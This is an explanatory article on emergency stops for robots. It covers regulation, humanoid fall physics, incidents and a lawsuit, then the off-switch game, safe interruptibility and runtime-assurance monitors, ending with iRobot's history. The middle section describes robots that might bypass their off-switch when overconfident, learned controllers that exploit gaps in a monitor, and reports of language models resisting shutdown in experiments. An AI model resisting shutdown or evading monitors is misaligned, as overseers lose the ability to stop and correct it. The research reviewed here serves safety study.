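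Article 14 stopped applying directly to machinery on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date of January 2027.

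It also postponed Article 14 for the systems that remain under it. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products still directly covered.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the change as reorganising duties rather than removing them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. This caution is fair, because the Omnibus requires the new rules to reflect the AI Act's "relevant requirements" but does not prescribe the wording of a stop function for machines.

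The new rules may hardly affect many warehouse robots, because a laser scanner that compares distances with a fixed zone can work without AI. They matter more for a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops the robot when it detects someone. The European Union now counts a component as having a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes AI that serves only to improve performance or convenience, such as a program that picks faster routes. But a component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

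The AI Act also excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. This exclusion depends on the purpose for which the system is supplied or used, while the Machinery Regulation's depends on what the machine was built for. An ordinary carrier that an army buys for a supply depot therefore had to meet the civilian machinery rules, but neither law requires a stop function on a carrier designed for the battlefield.

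## Humanoid robots: when stopping is itself dangerous

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a warehouse carrier stays where it is. A heavy robot can injure whoever it lands on, so an emergency stop that only cuts the power replaces one danger with another. Makers of humanoids have several ways to avoid this, but nearly all of them depend on parts of the robot still working after a fault.

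### Why a humanoid falls without power

A standing body stays upright only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet span. On a humanoid this area is about the size of a doormat, and the centre of mass is nearly a metre above it. The leg motors keep the knees from folding, and the ankles push back whenever the body starts to lean.

These corrections have to come quickly. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least 50 times a second. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the movement section, says that a humanoid that updates more slowly can barely move.

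Without power the corrections stop and the legs give way. The robot "can fall over and crush you", as the safety engineer Michele Silva puts it in a report carried by Mint. An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has a potential energy of

80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 706 joules.

The fall releases slightly less, about 630 joules, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 centimetres up. This is more than four times the energy of the loaded warehouse carrier at full speed.

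If the robot falls stiffly, like a plank of length L = 1.8 metres tipping over its lower edge, its head hits the floor at

√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second,

or 26 km/h. Starting from a lean of three degrees, the fall takes about 1.5 seconds, but the last 60 degrees take only 0.4. Someone who notices the robot only when it is clearly tipping has almost no time to step aside. A real robot with limp joints would probably buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, though in a direction that is hard to predict.

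Limiting a humanoid robot's walking speed makes collisions much milder, but the robot still falls just as hard. The Chinese standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, at which an 80 kg robot has only 10 joules of kinetic energy.

### What a robot can do instead of going limp

A robot that still has power can crouch or sit down before it switches off. If this lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, the motors absorb half of its potential energy on the way down. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which the motors lose power only once the machine is at rest. For the second or two it takes, the robot needs its battery, both legs, the sensor that measures its tilt and the program that keeps it balanced. Someone may have pressed the stop button because a knee jammed or the program froze, and either fault can prevent the robot from lowering itself safely.

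If a knee joint stops responding on 4NE1, a two-legged robot weighing 176 pounds (80 kg) from the German company Neura Robotics, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, the company's founder David Reger told a reporter. The collapse releases about as much energy as a sideways fall, but roughly within the robot's own footprint, so it mainly endangers someone holding on to it. The robot must still detect the fault and, presumably, control its remaining joints for a moment. This is the manufacturer's own account, and a convincing test would include collapses with several joints disabled and with a heavy box in the robot's arms.

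Damping requires less of the robot to keep working. Rainbow Robotics, a South Korean maker, fits an emergency stop button to the rear of its four-legged RBQ. According to its *emergency stop procedures*, pressing the button makes all the joints resist movement and ignore commands. The legs can then give way gradually. An electric motor can provide some of this resistance even without a battery if a switch connects its windings to each other, because the turning motor then generates a current that brakes it. But damping doesn't control where the robot lands, and it suits four-legged robots better than two-legged ones.

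Without such measures, even a robot with four legs can collapse. The Chinese maker Unitree warns in its *B1 User Manual* (2022) that the four-legged B1 drops flat on the ground if someone forces it to shut down while it is standing.

Alternatively, the robot can use its motors to keep its balance, much as an arm holds its position in a category 2 stop. This prevents a fall only if the battery, sensors, computer and motors all work. Because the motors stay on, it can't count as an emergency stop under ISO's rules. The robot also can't stay like this overnight. Unitree advises owners to lay the B1 down before a long wait because it may fall when the battery runs low.

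UBTECH, another Chinese maker, tells operators of one of its humanoids to press a button on the remote control if they lose control of its movements. This stiffens all the joints. A robot that freezes with both feet flat on the floor may stay up, but one that freezes in mid-stride can topple. If the remote control doesn't work in time, the operator must press an emergency stop button on the robot's back. It's hard to see how an operator could do that and still follow the company's instruction to stay out of reach of the arms and legs while the robot is moving.

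Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the problem by leaving out the legs. It mounts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics. Cutting the power then works almost as well as on a warehouse carrier, and little has to keep working apart from the brakes. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the robot "will not fall". That is plausible on a flat floor, though hard braking can tip any tall machine. A wheeled robot starts to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds

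g × b / h,

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.5, the limit is 5.9 m/s². If the robot lifts a heavy load and h rises to 0.9 metres, the limit drops to 3.3 m/s², which is still far more than ordinary braking. These are example values, not Dexmate's. The main disadvantage of wheels is that the robot can't climb stairs.

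Designers can also combine these methods. A separate circuit could give the robot two seconds to sit down, then cut the power whether or not it has done so. This would also stop a robot whose learned controller failed to respond to the stop command. But if the balance program is faulty, the robot may hit people during those two seconds. A shorter delay reduces that risk but makes falls more likely.

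### The driverless taxi that moved after it had stopped

A stop that includes further movement is safe only if the robot has correctly detected what is around it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath.

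Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their report, published in January 2024, the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

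Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible for a car after a minor collision, and sitting down is usually sensible for a humanoid, but either can be disastrous when a person is in the way. A humanoid that knocks somebody over and then crouches could come down on them with much of its 80 kg. The taxi could have stood still indefinitely without harming her further, but a humanoid that is losing its balance can't wait for someone to check the floor.

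### Robots that would not stop dancing

Makers say they know of no case in which a humanoid has seriously hurt or killed someone. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved light robots built for shows and research. In most of them, the robot stayed on its feet but was hard to stop.

In early 2026, a humanoid robot was entertaining guests at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when someone accidentally started a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). The robot was too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. An employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open the control app. Two more came to help, and all three had to duck under its swinging arms. The robot kept marching in place while they held it. The staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a dance move (KTVU,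 *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*). Some sauce spilled, but nobody was hurt.

Haidilao says that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and was performing preprogrammed movements in a tighter space than usual. The American Bazaar suggests that it may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. If the company is right, the robot was just dancing in the wrong place. The employees saw this at once but had to use an app while restraining the robot. A button on its body might have stopped it in seconds, and the three people holding it could have lowered it to the ground.

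Robots have hit two children in China. In one case, on 21 March in Shaanxi province, a dancing humanoid, believed to be a Unitree G1, struck a boy in the face with its arm. Handlers pulled it away, but it continued its routine in the middle of the ring, according to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026). The show area was cordoned off, but the boy stood within reach of the robot's arms.

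The second accident was on 1 June at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. A robot in a clown wig, again probably a G1, was performing martial arts near children without clear barriers and kicked a boy in the abdomen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) records that nobody has established the exact cause. Enikos' *Βίντεο* (2026) reports that the robot staggered back a few steps, then resumed its programme. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff had been slow to react. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), and some commentators called for buffer zones at robot shows. A buffer zone would probably have protected the boy better than a faster operator, because a kick takes a fraction of a second.

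A quick stop could still have prevented a second kick. The G1 weighs about 35 kg, and if its centre of mass is 0.65 metres up, it has about 220 joules of potential energy. That is enough to hurt a child, but with nobody within a metre or two, letting the robot fall is surely better than letting it continue. But a robot can still be dangerous after it falls. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, the robot tripped and then threw kung-fu kicks from the ground while the performers backed away, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). Rainbow Robotics says its RBQ can automatically stop or cut motor power when it detects a fall, which seems the right rule for show robots too.

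The operator's control can also be slow. To trigger the emergency stop on Unitree's R1 humanoid, the operator must hold two buttons together for more than five seconds, according to the *R1 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP. The long hold presumably keeps operators from dropping the robot by accident, but a robot can throw several punches in that time. The hold also fits poorly with ISO's principle that a single action should be enough.

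### A standard for robots that have to balance

Existing safety standards don't fully cover balancing robots. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industrial settings.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which the committee's members review before a wider vote. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the committee chose this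 definition partly because the industry can't agree on what a humanoid is.

The work received formal approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard. The standard will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, so it would not cover the restaurant in Cupertino, the amusement park in Urumqi or any private home. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into a workplace, is to follow.

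Meanwhile, manufacturers mostly keep people and humanoids apart. Agility, an Oregon company, has robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. The cage protects people from a falling robot, as a fence protects them from an industrial arm, and it needs no sensors or software. But it also prevents the robot from working beside people, which is the main reason to give a robot a human shape.

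Other companies want to replace the cage with sensors. Fort Robotics, based in Philadelphia, makes controllers that combine information from the robot and from devices around the workplace, so that the robot can account for a person's position and posture. The chip designer Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. A traditional emergency stop works without the main computer, but it can't detect whether cutting the power will make a humanoid fall. Engineers therefore have to give the safety system more information without exposing it to the main computer's faults, and each sensor or program they add can also fail.

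### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Outsiders rarely learn how a company handles such choices, but one account comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

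Gruendel says he pushed for an emergency stop button to protect employees who worked near the robots. The company allegedly cooperated at first and then more or less abandoned the effort, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Kalil's blog post on the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, describes the allegation as the removal of an emergency-stop certification. The law firm DDG also mentions Gruendel's advice to maintain a certified emergency stop. An uncertified button may work well, but there is less independent evidence of how often it will fail.

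According to the complaint, Gruendel calculated from impact tests in July 2025 that the robot could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. If this is accurate, employees would need a way to stop the robot from a distance, without having to approach it and press a button on its body.

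Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". According to the complaint, the company told him in September 2025 that the reason was a "change in direction". That discrepancy may help his retaliation claim, but it doesn't prove anything about the emergency stop, and his safety claims remain allegations.

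### China's off-switch for simulated emotion

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch while its body keeps running, according to the state-run Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026). The standard would also forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence, and it would create an interlock by requiring the user to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

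The standard is aimed at robots that work closely with people, for example in childcare and elderly care (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). An off-switch for the whole robot could be the wrong tool there, because a humanoid helping an elderly man out of bed must keep supporting him even if he wants it to stop calling him its dear friend.

So far this is only a plan. The ministry took public comments from 3 to 9 December and allowed 18 months for drafting, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The text may therefore be ready at about the same time as ISO 25785-1. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the manufacturers helping to write the Chinese standard. Eight other mandatory standards are also planned, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety.

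The emotional switch will be harder to build than a motor cutoff, because a robot has no separate circuit for affection that a relay could disconnect. If one language model produces both the content and the tone of what the robot says, the switch will most likely be an instruction to the software. Like the pause button on a robot vacuum, it will then work only if the software carries it out. Inspectors can easily see whether a motor has stopped, but they will have to judge whether a robot's conversation still counts as emotional.

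The user can reach this switch more easily than anyone else, but someone who depends on the robot's company may not want to press it. The ban on encouraging dependence may protect that person better because it doesn't require them to do anything.

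## The off-switch game: would a robot let itself be switched off?

The vacuums, carriers and humanoids described so far can be hard to stop, but none calculates whether it would do better without its stop button, as a more capable robot might. If a robot's program picks whichever action scores best on a fixed goal, switching off will usually score badly, because the robot can't work toward the goal while it is off.

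A robot can have a reason to disable its off-switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. Stuart Russell sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines the conditions under which a robot would leave its switch alone.

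### Acting, switching off or asking

The model has one human, one robot and one proposed action. The robot moves first. It can carry out the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, which may be negative, and let switching off count as 0. The robot tries to bring the human as much value as possible, but it has only probabilities for U. The human knows U, although she couldn't have written down all her preferences in advance.

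Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities. Switching itself off is worth 0, so without asking, the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0). If it asks, a rational human approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

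E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring to a rational human is therefore never worse for the robot, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot gains because the human's choice provides information about U. A switch that lightning trips at random provides no such information, and the robot would do at least as well without it.

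### Confident robots and fallible people

Suppose the action is worth +10 if it suits the human and −20 if it doesn't, and the robot puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.6. Its three choices are worth

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

switching off: 0,

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

At a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9. Deferring still wins, but only by 2. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

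0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e,

which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to make bypassing the switch worthwhile. A completely certain robot gains nothing by keeping its switch and loses if the human ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates. In that model, when the human is fallible, the robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain.

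The kind of error also matters, and nervous supervisors are a bigger problem here than inattentive ones. At a probability of 0.9, the loss from mistakes is 11e, of which 9e comes from stopping good actions and 2e from letting bad ones through. This robot has no reason to disable the button if the human never presses it, but it does if the human stops more than 22% of good actions.

All these figures depend on the robot's own estimates, which may be wrong. If a robot puts the probability at 0.99 and its supervisor errs 5% of the time, it values acting at 9.7 and deferring at about 9.4, so it bypasses her. If the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3, so the robot's overconfidence has made it harder to stop when someone should stop it.

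Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excessive uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Deferring can also be wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But the same calculation could lead an overconfident car to deny an adult passenger the off-switch too.

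A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting, the human would wrongly stop the +10 action 12% of the time but let the −20 action through only 2% of the time. The model seems to describe somebody with time to think fairly well, but not an operator who has seconds to decide.

### What the result takes for granted

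The most serious objection, raised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the result holds only for a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. A carrier that earns points for every box it moves has no reason to treat a press of the button as information about what its owner wants, and being switched off only loses it points.

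In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that a robot might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring. The robot must also lose nothing by asking, an assumption that Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) discuss in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. At a probability of 0.9 the robot gains only 2 by deferring, so it does better to act if waiting would lose it more than 2.

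Garber and colleagues mainly examine what happens when the human and the machine know different things. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to help her delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it makes the old system crash. All four combinations are equally likely.

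If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though she is perfectly rational, she does better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

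One remedy is to tell the person everything the assistant knows, since the assistant can then always defer to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only part of the missing information can make the assistant defer less often. Their model includes no penalty for bypassing her as such, and a real owner might accept a lower average payoff to have an assistant that always asks.

A robot can also misjudge which orders are mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model of her preferences can serve her better than one that follows every order. But a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about disobeys too often, and may serve her worse than one that always obeys. For example, a carrier robot whose model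 covered speed and battery use but not noise might ignore an order to slow down near an office. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that clearer instructions stopped several of them from resisting, and considers the evidence too limited to predict catastrophe.

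### When interruptions become part of the lesson

The off-switch game covers a single decision. When a robot keeps learning on the job, there is a further problem, as each interruption can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with a warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward.

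Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If every attempt counts equally, outdoor work earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though its owner considers the outdoor job more important and only wanted to keep the robot dry. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

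Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, such as standing still, rather than as part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning estimates the reward that each action leads to in each situation. When the robot arrives outside, Q-learning values the trip by the best action available there, which is carrying a box for a reward of 1, even if a person has just forced the robot to stand still. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half of its updates therefore use 0, so its estimate settles around 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by making Sarsa update with an action the robot would have chosen by itself.

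Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one way of behaving while the robot follows another. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the robot actually does. Interruptions can also bias policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test problems for learning programs. A simple change sometimes removes the bias, but Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm has such a fix.

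Their proof requires the robot to ignore some presses of the button at first, because if every interruption succeeded, it might never explore enough to learn its task. The share it ignores shrinks over time. Under one schedule the proof allows, the share is 1/ln t after t steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. The share shrinks faster under other schedules, but a robot that ignores any presses can't meet ISO's requirement that an emergency stop work at all times. It would need a second button that always works, and frequent use of that button could also keep it from learning parts of its task.

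The method also doesn't suit a planned shutdown, such as one at two o'clock every night. A robot should prepare for that by finishing its job or putting down its load, which it can't do if it behaves as though the shutdown will never come.

### A monitor outside the learned software

Many engineers would rather not depend on a robot's own calculation about whether to let itself be switched off. They put the stop outside the learned software, as on a factory robot with a separate safety channel, and add a simple monitor that can take control, an approach called runtime assurance.

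*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a common design, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine, and nobody has to prove it safe. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake. A monitor switches between them using a rule that engineers have to design for each use.

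The monitor must step in while the safe controller can still help. A warehouse carrier driving at full speed towards a wall one metre away may already be too close to stop in time. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that looks ahead to keep a simulated pendulum upright. Before each move, the monitor simulates the result and then up to 100 further steps, or five seconds, under the safe controller. If the pendulum would tip more than one radian (57°) from upright at any point, the safe controller takes over.

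In the original Simplex design, once the safe controller takes over, it stays in control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the neural network take control again, much as a robot can restart after a protective stop once the way is clear. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks while the machine runs instead of proving in advance that the safe controller is safe. They apply the method to neural networks that prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

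Runtime assurance addresses much of the problem posed by the off-switch game. In the game, the robot can always bypass the human, and it only has to decide whether it gains by doing so. A relay that the software can't reach prevents the bypass, however confident the robot is and however often its supervisor errs. Driving out of radio range wouldn't help the robot either, because its watchdog would stop it.

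But a learning robot may come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, some to dock one simulated spacecraft with another. With one type of monitor and an on-policy algorithm, controllers docked successfully in 92% of two-dimensional trials while the monitor was on, but in only 34% once the researchers turned it off, because they had learned to rely on it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats this reliance as an advantage, since the monitor provides a "hard safety floor" that the learned controller can use. That is reasonable as long as the monitor works, but if it fails, the robot is left with a controller that may never have learned to brake in time.

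Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers were less likely to depend on the monitor when they had points deducted each time it stepped in. In a three-dimensional version of the docking task, controllers penalized this way succeeded about as often without the monitor as with it. But the deduction makes interruptions part of the task, which Orseau and Armstrong were trying to avoid. The robot now has a reason to avoid triggering the monitor, which it can do by moving safely or by finding dangerous movements that the monitor doesn't measure.

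A monitor can only enforce rules that engineers have written down, such as limits on angle, speed or distance. The off-switch game starts from the assumption that people can't write down everything they want. A robot carrier can deliver medicine to the wrong ward while passing every check on its movements, so somebody still has to notice and call it back. A hard-wired stop also works for anyone who presses it, including a toddler, so designers who take the decision away from the robot must decide who can reach the button.

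## iRobot: navigation technology in a vacuum and in an army robot

In 2002 the American company iRobot supplied its PackBot to US troops in Afghanistan and began selling the Roomba, its robot vacuum. A human drove the PackBot, while the Roomba moved largely at random, although journalists have often described the Roomba as military technology adapted for the home. Both home and military robots later used mapping software, but it handles only some of the decisions an armed robot would have to make.

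### Two robots in one year

Three roboticists from MIT, Colin Angle, Helen Greiner and Rodney Brooks, founded iRobot in 1990. The PackBot began eight years later, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a machine that could climb stairs without human guidance, according to VentureBeat, which interviewed Angle. iRobot competed against Boeing and Lockheed and won $120,000 to write a proposal. The selection panel doubted that the design would work until a prototype drove up a flight of stairs on tracks. iRobot then received a $4 million contract.

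The finished PackBot still needed a human operator, who watched through its cameras and steered it with joysticks and buttons like those of a video game. Search teams used it in the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, and in July 2002 American soldiers in Afghanistan sent PackBots into caves ahead of them. In Iraq, bomb-disposal teams used them to examine roadside bombs from a distance.

The standard PackBot carried no weapon. Bomb-disposal teams could fit a disruptor, which fires a jet of water to break a bomb apart, and in 2007 iRobot and the stun-gun maker Taser announced a version with a stun gun. (Several other robot makers later pledged not to arm their machines.)

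A person drives the PackBot, so stopping it mostly means letting go of the joystick. The weak point is the radio link. American patrols carried jammers to block the signals that set off roadside bombs, and those jammers could also cut off a robot. Operators could use a fibre-optic cable instead, as long as it didn't snag. A PackBot without a link normally stands still, which is harmless in itself, but somebody may then have to walk up to a bomb to retrieve the robot.

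The Roomba went on sale in September 2002 for about $200. It had no driver and no map, and relied on the bumper and cliff sensors that most robot vacuums still have. Kerr and Krasnove (2013), in *The history of the Roomba*, put sales at a million by 2004.

### Did the vacuum learn from mine clearance?

iRobot's founders have told interviewers that the Roomba's way of covering a floor came from the company's work on robots that hunt for mines. The dates allow it. As Kerr and Krasnove record, iRobot introduced Ariel, a robot for removing mines on land and at sea, in 1996, six years before the vacuum.

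Other origins for the Roomba are at least as plausible as mine clearance. VentureBeat traces the robot's behaviour to Brooks's research at MIT, in which simple rules override one another and together produce useful movement. The early Roomba drove in spirals, followed walls, crossed rooms and turned at random angles after a collision. iRobot had also worked with Johnson Wax on a robot that cleaned the floors of supermarkets and shopping centres, a task much closer to vacuuming.

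The mathematics of random coverage makes a direct transfer less likely. Suppose a robot cleans a strip 17 centimetres wide at 0.3 metres per second. In a room of 15 square metres, it sweeps an area equal to the whole floor in about five minutes. A robot on a perfect route would then be finished. A robot moving at random has gone over some places several times and missed others, and if it has swept k times the area of the floor, the share it has missed is about

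e⁻ᵏ.

After five minutes (k = 1), the robot has missed 37% of the floor, and after 15 minutes (k = 3), 5%. That is fine for a vacuum, which will probably pick up the remaining dust on its next run. In a field with 100 mines, missing 5% would leave about five mines. To reduce the expected number of missed mines to 0.1, the robot would have to sweep the field almost seven times.

Military engineers studied random search in the 1990s, mainly for groups of cheap, expendable robots, so the founders' claim is plausible. But the claim is about where an idea came from, and showing that iRobot reused a particular program would take design records or code. The story also doesn't cover the PackBot, which didn't search for mines by itself and whose driver chose its route.

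### How the businesses separated

The first Roombas to make a map were the 900 series, released in 2015. iRobot had bought Evolution Robotics, a company with experience in visual mapping, for $74 million in 2012. In February 2016, iRobot agreed to sell its defence division, including the PackBot, to the investment firm Arlington Capital Partners, for $45 million according to VentureBeat. The division became Endeavor Robotics, which the sensor maker FLIR bought for $385 million in 2019.

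The consumer business did worse. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024 when European regulators objected. On 14 December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection, with a plan to hand the company over to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums and had become its main lender.

### How SLAM works

A robot needs a map to work out where it is, but it needs to know where it is to draw the map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) handles both problems by starting with a rough guess and repeatedly correcting it.

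The robot first predicts its new position from its own movements. Sensors count the wheel turns, and multiplying that count by the wheel's circumference gives the distance. This estimate drifts because wheels slip on rugs and sink into carpet. A small error in direction matters more, since a robot that is off by one degree ends up 17 centimetres to the side after ten metres.

Next, the software compares the sensor readings with those the map predicts for that position. A lidar, or laser scanner, may find a wall six centimetres further away than expected. A camera system tracks easily recognised features, such as the corner of a picture frame, and works out their positions from how they shift in the image as the robot moves.

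The third step corrects the position. The software doesn't simply believe the sensor, but weights each estimate by how reliable it is. Suppose the wheels put the robot 2.00 metres along a corridor with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and the lidar puts it at 1.94 metres with a typical error of 5. In a common method, the weights are one divided by the square of the error, here 100 and 400, so the corrected position is

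(100 × 2.00 + 400 × 1.94) / 500 = 1.952 metres,

with a typical error of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 metres, slightly smaller than that of either measurement alone. The walls on the map have errors of their own, and SLAM corrects them too.

Small errors still build up. If the robot drives 40 metres through several rooms and returns to the hall, the map may place it 40 centimetres from where it started. Once the software recognises the hall, it closes the loop by shifting the end of the route by 40 centimetres, the halfway point by about 20 and the rest in proportion, so that the rooms fit together. If it mistakes one hotel corridor for another that looks the same, this correction distorts the whole map.

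Homes are harder to navigate because people move chairs and draw curtains. The 900 series needed at least some light to navigate. Angle told VentureBeat that success meant cleaning a home "20, 50, or 100 times in a row". The Roomba i7 of 2018 could work out its position again after someone picked it up and put it down elsewhere.

### What the map leaves open

A basic SLAM map records which places are occupied and which are free. A chair leg, a sleeping cat and a kneeling child may all show up as a small occupied patch. A second program has to identify the object, and a third has to determine what the robot may do near it. The rules for a robot vacuum are simple, because it should avoid nearly every object and clean the rest of the floor.

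Military robots can use the same software. iRobot researchers fitted experimental PackBots with laser scanners so that the robots could map streets and follow them without a driver. Such a robot might reliably reach the right street corner, but its map would not show who is standing there or whether shooting at them is allowed.

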